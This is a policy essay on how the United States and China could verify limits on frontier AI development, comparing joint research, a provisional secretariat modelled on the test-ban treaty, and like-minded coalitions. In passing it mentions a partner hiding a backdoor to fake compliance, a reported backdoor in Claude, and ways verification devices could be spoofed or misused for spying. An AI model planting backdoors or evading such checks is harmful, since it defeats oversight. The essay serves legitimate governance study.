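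A host government would have to accept more under continuous checking than under occasional visits, and Dong does not discuss whether Beijing would allow foreign equipment to stay in Chinese data centres. The article is best read as one Chinese security scholar's view of what is fair. It is useful for designing a proposal to Beijing, but it does not establish how Beijing would respond.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre where Dong works, is more cautious. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Xiao would begin with emergency contact points, a technical working group that meets regularly, and meetings online or in third countries. Researchers need to be able to disagree at these meetings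 without worrying that attendance will cost them a visa or harm their employer. A builder with a laboratory in a third country could host such meetings if its security rules did not keep Chinese nationals out.

Xiao also describes how the United States and China already distrust each other's hardware and software. Washington has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude's internal use. Chinese authorities have also questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Each country would be just as suspicious of a sealed monitoring box from the other.

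### Research that rivals could share

Twelve American, European and Chinese authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026, a few days after the Shenzhen summit. The paper examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that can be checked, and discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Network taps and neutral data centres would presumably count as infrastructure-based.

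Shih and colleagues treat mutually trusted research and development as a subject in its own right, which supports involving both sides while a tool is still being designed. They also write that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as contact with public authorities and industry. The paper is good evidence that people on both sides can discuss the subject in the same terms, but not that their governments would accept any of the three approaches.

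Verification may be a comparatively safe subject for joint work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers four areas of research: verification methods, protocols and best practices, shared infrastructure, and model evaluation. For each, the researchers asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. They judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

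Bucknall and colleagues reason that verification usually confirms a fact the prover already knows. A method for proving how much computing a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. An evaluation, by contrast, may uncover a new ability, and testing for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons involves sensitive information from the start. They acknowledge that verification still carries some of each risk.

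| Risk | How it could arise in verification research | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI in general | Mathematical analysis of a model reveals properties its developers did not know about | Work on narrow claims, such as the computing used in a training run |
| Helping a rival catch up | The rival gains more from such a discovery | Restrict checks to facts that all parties already know |
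| Exposing secrets | Engineers need details of existing chips, or inspectors see how a site is guarded | Use devices that do not depend on the chip's design |
| Sabotage | A partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Develop in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws |

The last two rows favour a builder that works on devices separate from the chip and can publish its designs. Separate devices need fewer chip secrets than on-chip mechanisms do, and a classified laboratory cannot publish its designs.

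Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. It lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, carrying only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. The country being observed may inspect the plane before take-off or supply its own plane instead. These options resemble a rival's rights to inspect a network tap and to build its own. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the American and Soviet experts who measured nuclear tests together in 1988.

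The study is a structured judgement and involved no experiment or survey of officials. It covers only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, and everyone who wrote it worked at institutions in North America or Europe. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann helped write both this study and the November 2026 paper, so the two are not fully independent. The study's conclusion is also about research, and a government might let its academics study network taps with foreigners but still refuse to connect one to a military contractor's data centre.

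### The case for working separately

A sceptic can explain nearly everything above without assuming that either government wants to be checked. Talks and hotlines require little of them, and both leaders can praise human control while their companies race. Verification also poses a severe physical problem. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it is hardest where inspectors must enter sites that mix permitted and banned work. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to identify, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is more like the fermenter, since the same chips can switch within a day from serving customers to training a forbidden model.

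Even a sincere government might find it hard to follow through. The Asia Society argues that neither country has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. It expects one or two years of work to produce a loose set of expert channels and small confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty. A builder that needs Beijing to sign off may struggle even to find out who has the authority to do so.

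These difficulties lead some experts to prefer separate national efforts. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called his version "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026). He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He argues that each country should reduce the risks of its own systems, whatever the other does, because its own security requires it. The two would still share warnings and some testing methods, in official talks or unofficial meetings of experts.

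Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that improve safety far more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. He would not trade looser controls on chip exports for safety promises, because a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he advises the Americans to walk away. His position fits the first CCTV condition in that both would keep safety apart from commercial rivalry, although Beijing regards the chip controls as part of that rivalry.

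Parallel work on verification has a solid technical rationale. Each side trusts equipment it has built itself, and separate teams would have fewer chances to steal secrets or plant backdoors. A country can also share a design without setting up a joint project. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, which was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

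Sheehan hopes to build confidence that the other side understands the risks, but he accepts that American officials could not simply rely on a Chinese assurance that a test had taken place. A limit on AI development would need evidence that tests had taken place, and two national systems could supply it only if they were compatible. If an American tap and a Chinese tap fingerprint the same data in different ways, neither government can use the other's records. Separate teams would therefore have to agree at least on the record format, the fingerprinting method and the claims to be checked.

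That much coordination looks compatible with what both governments have said so far. It would require no global regulator or shared laboratory, and the working group Xiao proposes could handle it. Finding the second team is the harder problem, because few people in mainland China are known to work on treaty verification. The parallel effort may therefore have engineers on only one side.

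## A provisional international secretariat

A provisional international secretariat could employ American and Chinese specialists side by side and train engineers from countries that do little verification work of their own. Governments have set up such secretariats for treaties not yet in force. The longest-lived one has served the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, for almost 30 years.

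### How the test-ban secretariat works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Eight weeks later its signatories created a Preparatory Commission, whose Provisional Technical Secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. The signatories thought the verification system would have to be fully working when the treaty took effect, according to *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024), a guide from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

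Every signatory belongs to the Commission, which had 187 members at the end of 2025. The members usually meet twice a year and aim to decide by consensus. One working group deals with money and administration, and another with verification. The members elect a chair, from Côte d'Ivoire in 2025 and from Latvia in 2026, and appoint an outside auditor, currently the Auditor-General of Kenya.

Most of the money comes from assessed contributions, the share of the cost that each member owes every year. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a 2026 budget of $139.3 million, compared with $128.1 million in 2018. The 2026 figure is calculated at one dollar per euro, and at the July 2025 exchange rate it would be about $149 million. The Secretariat had 278 people in 2018 and 325 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025, 218 of them in verification.

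The United States kept paying most of its share after its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the Commission's funding is not secure. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from roughly 94% a year earlier, and only 104 members had paid in full.

The Commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.1 billion, of which around 80% went to verification, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). The plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations pick up shocks in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified 293 of them, and they send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to members. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests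 between 2006 and 2017, so a provisional body can run a working system for decades without a treaty in force.

On-site inspection, the most intrusive part of the test-ban system, remains unused because no member can demand one on another's territory until the treaty takes effect. Until then, the Secretariat can only train inspectors and hold exercises. It chose Namibia to host a full-scale practice inspection in 2026, the first since 2014. Much of the equipment for AI verification is closer to these inspections, which governments have held back, than to seismometers, which can detect an explosion from another country. A network tap, for example, has to sit inside the data centre it monitors.

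Even the stations need the host state's permission. After almost three decades, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement on matters such as customs clearance and tax exemption for the equipment, and 42 of those agreements were in force.

### Both treaty commissions started from a signed text

The commission that prepared the chemical weapons inspectorate lasted less time. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission started work in The Hague the next month. Its staff trained inspectors, chose equipment and drafted procedures. The convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and it took effect in April 1997. The new inspectorate was at work within about two months, although the commission had failed to settle a list of questions and left them to it.

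Both commissions built verification infrastructure before their treaties entered into force, but after diplomats had decided what the treaties would ban and what inspectors could do. The test-ban treaty even lists the monitoring stations. No AI treaty has been signed, so a secretariat founded now would have to work out which claims to check as well as how to check them. An older, less well-known body faced that situation.

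| Body | Years | Text it started from | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976–1996 | None | Design a monitoring system and test it with data that states volunteered |
| Chemical weapons commission | 1993–1997 | Signed convention | Train inspectors, choose equipment, draft procedures |
| Test-ban commission | Since 1996 | Signed treaty | Build and run stations, practise inspections |

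### Twenty years of work without a treaty

In the early 1970s seismologists met occasionally in Geneva to discuss how to detect underground nuclear tests. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would achieve nothing and that experts needed a standing group with a clear mandate. On 22 July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly, founded the Group of Scientific Experts. It told the Group to specify an international monitoring system made up of a network of seismic stations, links to carry the data, and centres to process them. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), by an Italian seismologist who was a member of the Group, describes its founding and mandate.

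Two days before the Group's founding, Nigeria's ambassador, B. Akporode Clark, complained that the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament was turning into a forum for "endless scientific studies" unconnected to any draft treaty (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirteenth Meeting*, 1976). Nigeria still sent an expert to the Group's first session.

Console's list of participants suggests that the Soviet Union did not attend that session, in August 1976, but joined within a year. China was an observer in the early 1980s and a full participant by 1991. A group on AI verification could likewise start without one rival government, as long as it kept a place open and postponed the decisions that government would want to help make.

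Governments appointed the experts, who worked by consensus under a Swedish chair and a Norwegian scientific secretary. The third report, issued by the Group's parent body, by then renamed the Conference on Disarmament (1984), drew on more than 200 national papers and won unanimous approval. National institutions did most of the research and paid for it. The Group agreed on formats and procedures, compared results and organised trials.

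The early exchanges were modest. Analysts read the arrival time and strength of each tremor from their own seismographs and sent the numbers through the weather services' telecommunications network. A larger trial in 1984 used the same kind of summary data. In 1991 the Group added the recorded waveforms themselves, which take up far more space. A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1991) describes that test: 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them separately. Fewer than 2% of the messages had formatting errors, but other results were poor:

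- About a fifth of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline.
- The centres could not link more than half of the signals to any event.
- All four centres reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins.

Four competent teams with shared data and agreed rules had reached different results, and none of them had a reason to cheat. If a treaty had been in force, governments might have taken some of those differences for evasion. The Group found them before any treaty depended on the results, and began revising its procedures. A third trial began in 1995 and eventually involved more than 50 countries. Its prototype data centre contributed to the one in Vienna.

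The Group could not enter a site or require anyone to hand over data. It was also slow. The trial it agreed to in 1987 took place in 1991. After 15 years it had still not studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, though it had called the question crucial in its own report. AI verifiers have a similar problem when they interpret mismatches.

Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the diplomats who negotiated the treaty from 1994 to 1996 relied heavily on the Group's work. Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary for all 20 years, so this is an insider's judgement, but the treaty's seismic network does closely follow the system the Group tested. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), an outside assessment by VERTIC, a London nonprofit that works on verification, credits the Group with keeping the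 idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. Neither account shows that the Group brought the treaty about. The Cold War had to end first, and the negotiators then had a tested design to work from.

### An AI version of the 1991 trial

Earthquakes gave seismologists harmless test signals every day, and many countries already ran seismic stations for science. AI engineers have no comparable network of taps in data centres, where the traffic contains customers' data and companies' secrets.

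An AI trial could get around this by creating its own traffic. The organisers would run openly available models on invented requests, fingerprint the records and send the same set to laboratories in Beijing, Washington and two other capitals. They would falsify some records without revealing which. Each laboratory would re-run the work and list the records that failed. Comparing the lists would show how often genuine records fail, how many falsified ones go undetected and whether the four laboratories agree. The trial would need ordinary computers and an agreed record format, but no access to commercial data centres.

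The trial would suit two governments that prefer to work separately, because each could write its own software and the trial would test whether the two versions were compatible. It would not show whether a tap can withstand attack or keep up with a large cluster, and it would not help to find hidden data centres.

### Who could give the mandate?

The UN General Assembly could create an expert group by majority vote, with no veto. VERTIC consulted 33 researchers, diplomats and officials in Vienna and Pretoria about a similar group for nuclear disarmament. Participants at both meetings thought the mandate should come from the Assembly, because this would give every state a share in the work and might bring long-term funding. Brazil and Norway later proposed such a group. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* quotes their representatives as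 stressing that the group would develop verification approaches without designing a particular regime. The same restriction would suit an AI group, since governments could take part without accepting any limit in advance.

The Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise research for governments but don't recommend policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other interested groups. Neither body has laboratories or a mandate to build anything, and their remit excludes military uses. The panel could review the results of a trial, and governments could use the Dialogue to find partners for one. The United States is the main obstacle to a larger role. It voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026, and President Trump has since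 repeated his opposition to global rules.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, recommends focusing on computing power because advanced AI needs a great deal of it and chips are easier to count than data or algorithms. One option is a reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a very large training run, and the cloud provider would check for that notice before supplying the chips. The brief also covers neutral data centres and devices added to existing hardware.

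The experts the board consulted disagreed widely about how feasible it is to build hardware that could verify compliance between states. The most optimistic thought such hardware could reach production at scale with tens of millions of dollars and two years of work, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The group included Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager, who wrote much of the existing literature, so the brief is not independent support for their views. It leaves the political difficulties aside and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the UN's position. The brief is a useful sign of interest within the UN system, but it does not give anyone a mandate.

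Governments could also found a new agency with its own statute. *An IAEA for AI* (2026), one individual's open letter to two authors at Anthropic, proposes an International AI Verification Agency. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would be independent but linked to the UN, so that no veto in the Security Council could block its creation. Its first legal duty would be to commission the verification method it would later administer. The letter argues that engineers can develop a method quickly, whereas building an institution that governments trust takes about a decade.

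The test-ban history only partly supports this. The signatories founded the Commission in eight weeks and opened its secretariat four months later, but experts took 20 years to develop the monitoring system. On the political side, the slow part was agreeing on the treaty, which no early agency can guarantee. The letter also treats on-chip reporting as nearly ready, although Baker and colleagues found unsolved security problems. Its most useful idea is the agency's first duty, to commission and test methods. This would give the agency real work before any treaty existed, and it would not need to employ every engineer itself.

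A mandate like the one given to the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 looks more attainable for now than a new agency. That group came from a forum where the two main rivals had equal standing, and its task was to study and test. The American and Chinese officials who run the new AI dialogue could give a technical group a similar task, choose a chair from a third country and invite other states to send experts. This would create no global rules for Trump to reject. Other countries would have less say than a vote in the General Assembly would give them, and the group would have to widen its membership before its designs became standards for everyone.

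### How such a body would fare on the four tests

Legitimacy is the secretariat's clearest strength. A body like the test-ban Commission can show which states consented to it, publishes its accounts and answers to members who can replace its chair. An expert group with a narrower mandate would have less authority but also less power to misuse. Either should expire after a fixed term unless governments renew it, because a provisional body can last much longer than its founders expected.

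The United States and China have accepted test-ban monitoring without ratifying the treaty. Both host stations, and the Commission certified another Chinese one in 2025. Ringdal and colleagues point out that member states decide for themselves whether a suspicious event was a violation, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on its secretariat for that judgement. This may be partly why the two countries accept the monitoring. An AI secretariat could, like the test-ban Commission, certify equipment and distribute results but leave accusations to governments. Washington and Beijing might find that easier to accept than a verdict from international officials. Smaller states would need help interpreting the evidence, similar to the training and equipment the Commission already gives national data centres.

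Members have also accepted software from a rival. The US government was developing monitoring software for its own use and gave it to the Vienna data centre. Experts from 25 national centres were testing the latest version in 2025. This precedent suggests that states might accept open verification code from a rival, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept sealed chips.

A secretariat's weakest point at the start would be competence, since it would have to recruit specialists and find data centres willing to admit them. The risk of capture is harder to judge. Shared dues reduce dependence on any one funder, but they do not remove it when a few members pay most of the bill. To fund the agency, *An IAEA for AI* proposes that Anthropic provide about $1 billion, held in escrow until others contribute, and that payment be a condition of recognition as a legitimate developer of advanced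 AI. Wide participation would stop any one company from dominating the agency, but the industry as a whole still could, and the letter offers contributors "a hand in writing the rules" as a reason to join.

### What spying did to the Iraq inspections

An intelligence service can misuse an inspectorate without controlling its budget or leadership. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments to lend it staff, equipment and intelligence. Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, so the inspectors had good reason to accept help. With American, British and Israeli assistance, they listened to Iraqi communications to learn how officials moved material before an inspection.

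American newspapers reported in early 1999 that technicians working for US intelligence had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM's remote cameras. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons, and the information went to Washington without UNSCOM's leaders knowing.

The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The reports of spying confirmed part of what Iraq had long alleged, and UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Inspections resumed only in November 2002. Iraq's years of obstructing the inspectors and the Security Council's divisions over sanctions also contributed to the gap. But because of the spying, UNSCOM could no longer claim to be independent,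 and Iraq had a strong argument for keeping it out.

A device inside an AI data centre would be a more tempting target than a camera at a missile site, because the traffic may include government work and the models themselves. An AI secretariat should therefore employ its own inspectors and refuse donated equipment that it cannot take apart. The host should be able to examine every unit and record everything that leaves it, as Cankaya's network tap design allows. Direct employment has limits, since an official can still be loyal to a government. The test-ban Commission accepts experts paid by their governments, which saves money but restores some of the risk that UNMOVIC's staffing rule was meant to reduce.

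### Would it be too slow, and could it find the engineers?

Consensus among 187 members would be a poor way to choose a chip design. The Group of Scientific Experts had fewer members and still took four years to prepare one trial. AI developers replace their models and hardware much faster than that, and the people who want a pause may need tools within a year or two. Recruitment looks just as difficult, since Milton estimates that the whole field has about 15 full-time engineers. The test-ban Secretariat has more than 14 times that number working on verification alone.

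Some of the delay is avoidable. Members could approve a budget and a short list of claims to test, then leave technical choices to a small group that meets every week. The AI trial described above could use existing computers and communications, whereas the seismologists had to wait for better ones. A few states could also start the trial and admit others later, as the Group did. But governments could not hurry the decision to let foreign equipment into sensitive data centres.

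A secretariat that hired all 15 engineers would stop the projects they already work on. The test-ban Commission avoids this problem by buying much of what it needs. In 2025 it committed about $96 million to purchases and contracts, and it relies on local operators to run many of its stations. An AI secretariat could do the same with a core staff of perhaps 20 or 30 people, who would write specifications, pay competing teams to build systems that meet them, arrange attacks on those systems and publish what failed. It still couldn't find 20 or 30 specialists at once, but some of the jobs call for experience in running tests, contracts or secure sites, which people from nuclear and chemical inspectorates already have.

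A provisional secretariat would depend on others for its first working devices. It would be better suited to running trials, certifying equipment and holding shared records, where trust in the organisation matters more than speed. Even for this smaller role, a few governments would need to provide money and test sites before the rest had agreed to join.

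## A coalition of like-minded states

A few governments could start without waiting for a secretariat or for China to respond. They would pool money, data centres and specialists, agree among themselves on how to check AI work, and invite rivals to join once they had results to show. The cost to each government would be small. Five members paying £3 million a year each would raise £15 million, equal to Milton's highest estimate of all spending on technical research for international coordination.

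The main attraction of a coalition is speed, since five officials can settle a specification in an afternoon. Allies also have standing agreements for sharing secrets, so their engineers could study classified attacks on chips together from the first day. If a rival were later invited to join, its engineers could examine a working system and a record of its past failures, which are easier to judge than a proposal.

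A rival cannot check a tap, though, if its security depends on something its designers are not allowed to publish. A coalition would do better to publish the design and use its classified expertise only to test the equipment by attacking it.

### Amodei's order: democracies, then everyone

Dario Amodei set out the best-known plan of this kind in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes three steps for slowing AI development. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, taking into account how hard compliance is to verify. Amodei says the steps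 need not come strictly in this order.

The plan would let democracies negotiate from a position of strength. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial lead in computing power. Amodei wants to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China is being invited to join last and stay behind in AI.

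An earlier essay by Amodei, from June 2026, drew criticism on these grounds. It proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objected to democracies walling themselves off. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argued in more detail that verifiers need to see the places where the risks are, many of which lie outside the coalition, and that governments have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan grants that inspection is difficult, citing the 2001 collapse of talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, but sees this as a reason to begin early.

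Ryan wrote before the September essay, which does include a global step. Much of the disagreement disappears if limits on companies and the design of measuring equipment follow different timetables. Democracies can limit their own companies first, which would partly meet CCTV's demand that American rules bind American companies. But moving first on limits is no reason to finish the equipment before Chinese engineers have seen it.

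### What Britain and Norway built

The closest precedent began in 2007, when Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, started to study how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so the Norwegians had to be confident that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how one is made.

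Britain and Norway worked on managed access, a set of procedures that let inspectors into a sensitive building while the host covers or removes what they must not see. They also worked on an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or red light. Their engineers designed and built prototypes of the device together, so that neither side had to accept one made by the other. The sealed cluster in Cankaya's design is a similar barrier for AI, which examines confidential data and releases little more than a list of passes.

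In June 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in Norway with the roles reversed. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, and Britons played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. A second exercise followed in Britain in 2010. VERTIC observed the project.

Other countries could copy this role reversal at little expense. A country with a leading AI company could send its engineers to inspect a data centre in a country without one, and they would soon learn how much access an inspector needs. But Britain and Norway are NATO allies, and nobody in the exercise had a real warhead to hide. The work produced methods that two friendly countries could accept. The two later formed a partnership with the United States and Sweden, but it included no rivals either.

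### Why Russia and China did not stay

A larger coalition did try to include the rivals. In December 2014 the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. More than 25 countries took part, including Britain, France and many states without nuclear weapons. They divided warhead dismantlement into 14 steps and worked out what an inspector would need to check at each. Later they held practical exercises, including a mock dismantlement at Jülich in Germany in 2019. The partnership produced procedures, studies and trained people, but no permanent inspectorate or monitoring network.

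Russia and China sent observers during the first phase, which ran from 2015 to 2017. Neither continued into the second, which began in 2018, and neither appears to have published a full explanation. One likely reason is that Russia's relations with Washington were already bad, as it had annexed Crimea nine months before the partnership's launch. Another is that the State Department had convened the partnership and helped set its direction, which observers could do little to change.

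China also began as an observer in the Group of Scientific Experts but stayed and became a full participant, perhaps because the group decided by consensus. Two cases are not enough to establish why one observer stayed and another left, especially since the politics of the two periods differed greatly. Still, an AI coalition that wants China to stay should offer it a share in decisions as well as observer status.

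### The coalitions that already exist

Governments have formed two large AI groups since late 2025, one around each rival, and neither has announced any work on verifying limits to AI development.

The American coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it an "economic security coalition". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including the European Union, after a summit in June. The founding declaration is not binding.

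On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed a further accord, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed to set up five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the accord as political cooperation without treaty-like obligations. The text does not name China, but it covers economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology, and Beijing almost certainly read it as aimed at China.

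Pax Silica does have money for one kind of checking. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a plan called the Silicon Highway, which would start in Panama. The plan would combine cryptographic shipment records with cargo manifests and customs declarations, and use AI to flag suspicious cargo. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a single award, more than double Milton's highest estimate for the whole verification field. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received an award. It was also unclear how much of a separate $250 million fund the department had committed or spent.

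Records of where chips were shipped would be useful for a chip register, but they would not show what the chips compute after they arrive. The funding also comes under a programme called Economic Statecraft, and Beijing would have one more reason to refuse a register that grew out of that programme.

China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members after later accessions, none of them in the G7. By November, Chinese officials counted 38 members, and China had become the first country to approve the agreement domestically, according to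 EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

WAICO's priorities are to build AI skills in developing countries, match suppliers with users, and support the UN's work on AI. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council may create working groups and admit observers, so members could add verification later. Training might be the easiest place to start. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to Caixin Global, and even 50 of them in verification would outnumber the field's current full-time engineers.

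| Coalition | Members | Purpose | Work on AI verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment | Planned cargo tracking only |
| San Francisco Declaration | United States and nine partners | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | None announced |
| WAICO | 29 signatories in July 2026, 38 by November | Build skills, industrial cooperation, support the UN | None announced |
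| MIRI's 2025 draft | United States and China, then others | Stop the development of superintelligence | Central, but only a proposal |

At a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts saw WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. Some also worried that the two groupings together would entrench the division of AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp.

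### A coalition with both rivals inside

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states may join the council later, but it is meant to stay small so that the rules can change quickly. A technical body coordinates the checks, but the agreement also supports separate verification by the United States and China, so neither has to rely on the body's findings.

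The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to rule out repeating the training runs of some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

The case for including both the United States and China rests on how soon others would catch up. Rough estimates from 2025 suggest that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. AI has moved faster since then, but the argument does not depend on the exact number of months. A coalition of democracies that restrained only itself would also have limited time before a Chinese company caught up.

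The draft's weakness is that neither government has offered to join, and its drafters admit that the political will does not yet exist. A builder can still copy its structure on a much smaller scale. Two national teams could share a council of four or five people with authority over record formats and test results, but not over anyone's AI models.

### Skilled, but not neutral

A coalition led by the United States would probably have the best facilities of any builder. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. American data centres could supply the traffic, mix of chips and ordinary faults needed to test a network tap before anyone relies on it. Britain could add the expertise of its AI Security Institute. A coalition around China would have fewer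 large clusters and, so far, hardly any known specialists in treaty verification.

Neither coalition would do well on acceptability. After the San Francisco signing, China's Foreign Ministry repeated that governments should not form exclusive blocs in AI. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state-owned Science and Technology Daily, went further and accused the signatories of turning supply chains into instruments of strategic competition. Such criticism is predictable from a state newspaper, but a builder needs to know what Beijing is prepared to say in public. Washington would hardly be more willing to accept a device certified in Shanghai.

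Legitimacy is easier to establish within a coalition because members consent, pay and can leave. But their consent does not bind outsiders, and even their own citizens may object. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes large protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A verification laboratory would be far smaller, but people living nearby might have similar objections to foreign officials and secret equipment.

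The leading member is the most likely to capture the coalition. If Washington supplies most of the money and computers, it can steer the coalition towards checking claims that suit it, such as where Chinese companies obtained their chips, and away from checking claims about US military models. Equal contributions would reduce this risk a little. Requiring every check to run first in the leading member's own data centres would reduce it more, because a government is less likely to design an unfair check if it must undergo that check itself.

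### Can one side's tool become neutral later?

Most verification designs would use SHA-256, a standard method of producing the hashes with which a network tap fingerprints data. The US National Security Agency designed it, and the US government published it in the early 2000s. Cryptographers around the world have since tried to break it without success, and people who dislike the agency rely on it every day. Its origin matters little because anyone can read the method, write their own version and check that it produces the same hashes.

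China has its own hash standard, SM3. A Chinese regulator might insist on it for equipment in Chinese data centres, and an American one would probably insist on SHA-256. If each tap supported only one standard, the two blocs would have incompatible records, because nobody can convert one kind of hash into the other without the original data, which the prover keeps. Building taps to compute both hashes from the start would avoid this with some extra processing, and would be much easier than changing a million taps after installation.

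So two systems need not be incompatible. The danger lies in small decisions that each bloc takes alone because they seem too technical to negotiate. A coalition that wants its tools to outlive its own membership could commit itself early to a few rules:

- It publishes designs, test results and successful attacks, and keeps out any technology that export law would stop it from giving to Chinese engineers.
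- It treats record formats and the list of claims as provisional until engineers from the other bloc have had, say, six months to comment.
- A rival that joins gets the same vote as the founders and may reopen earlier decisions.
- Every member may manufacture its own devices from the shared design.

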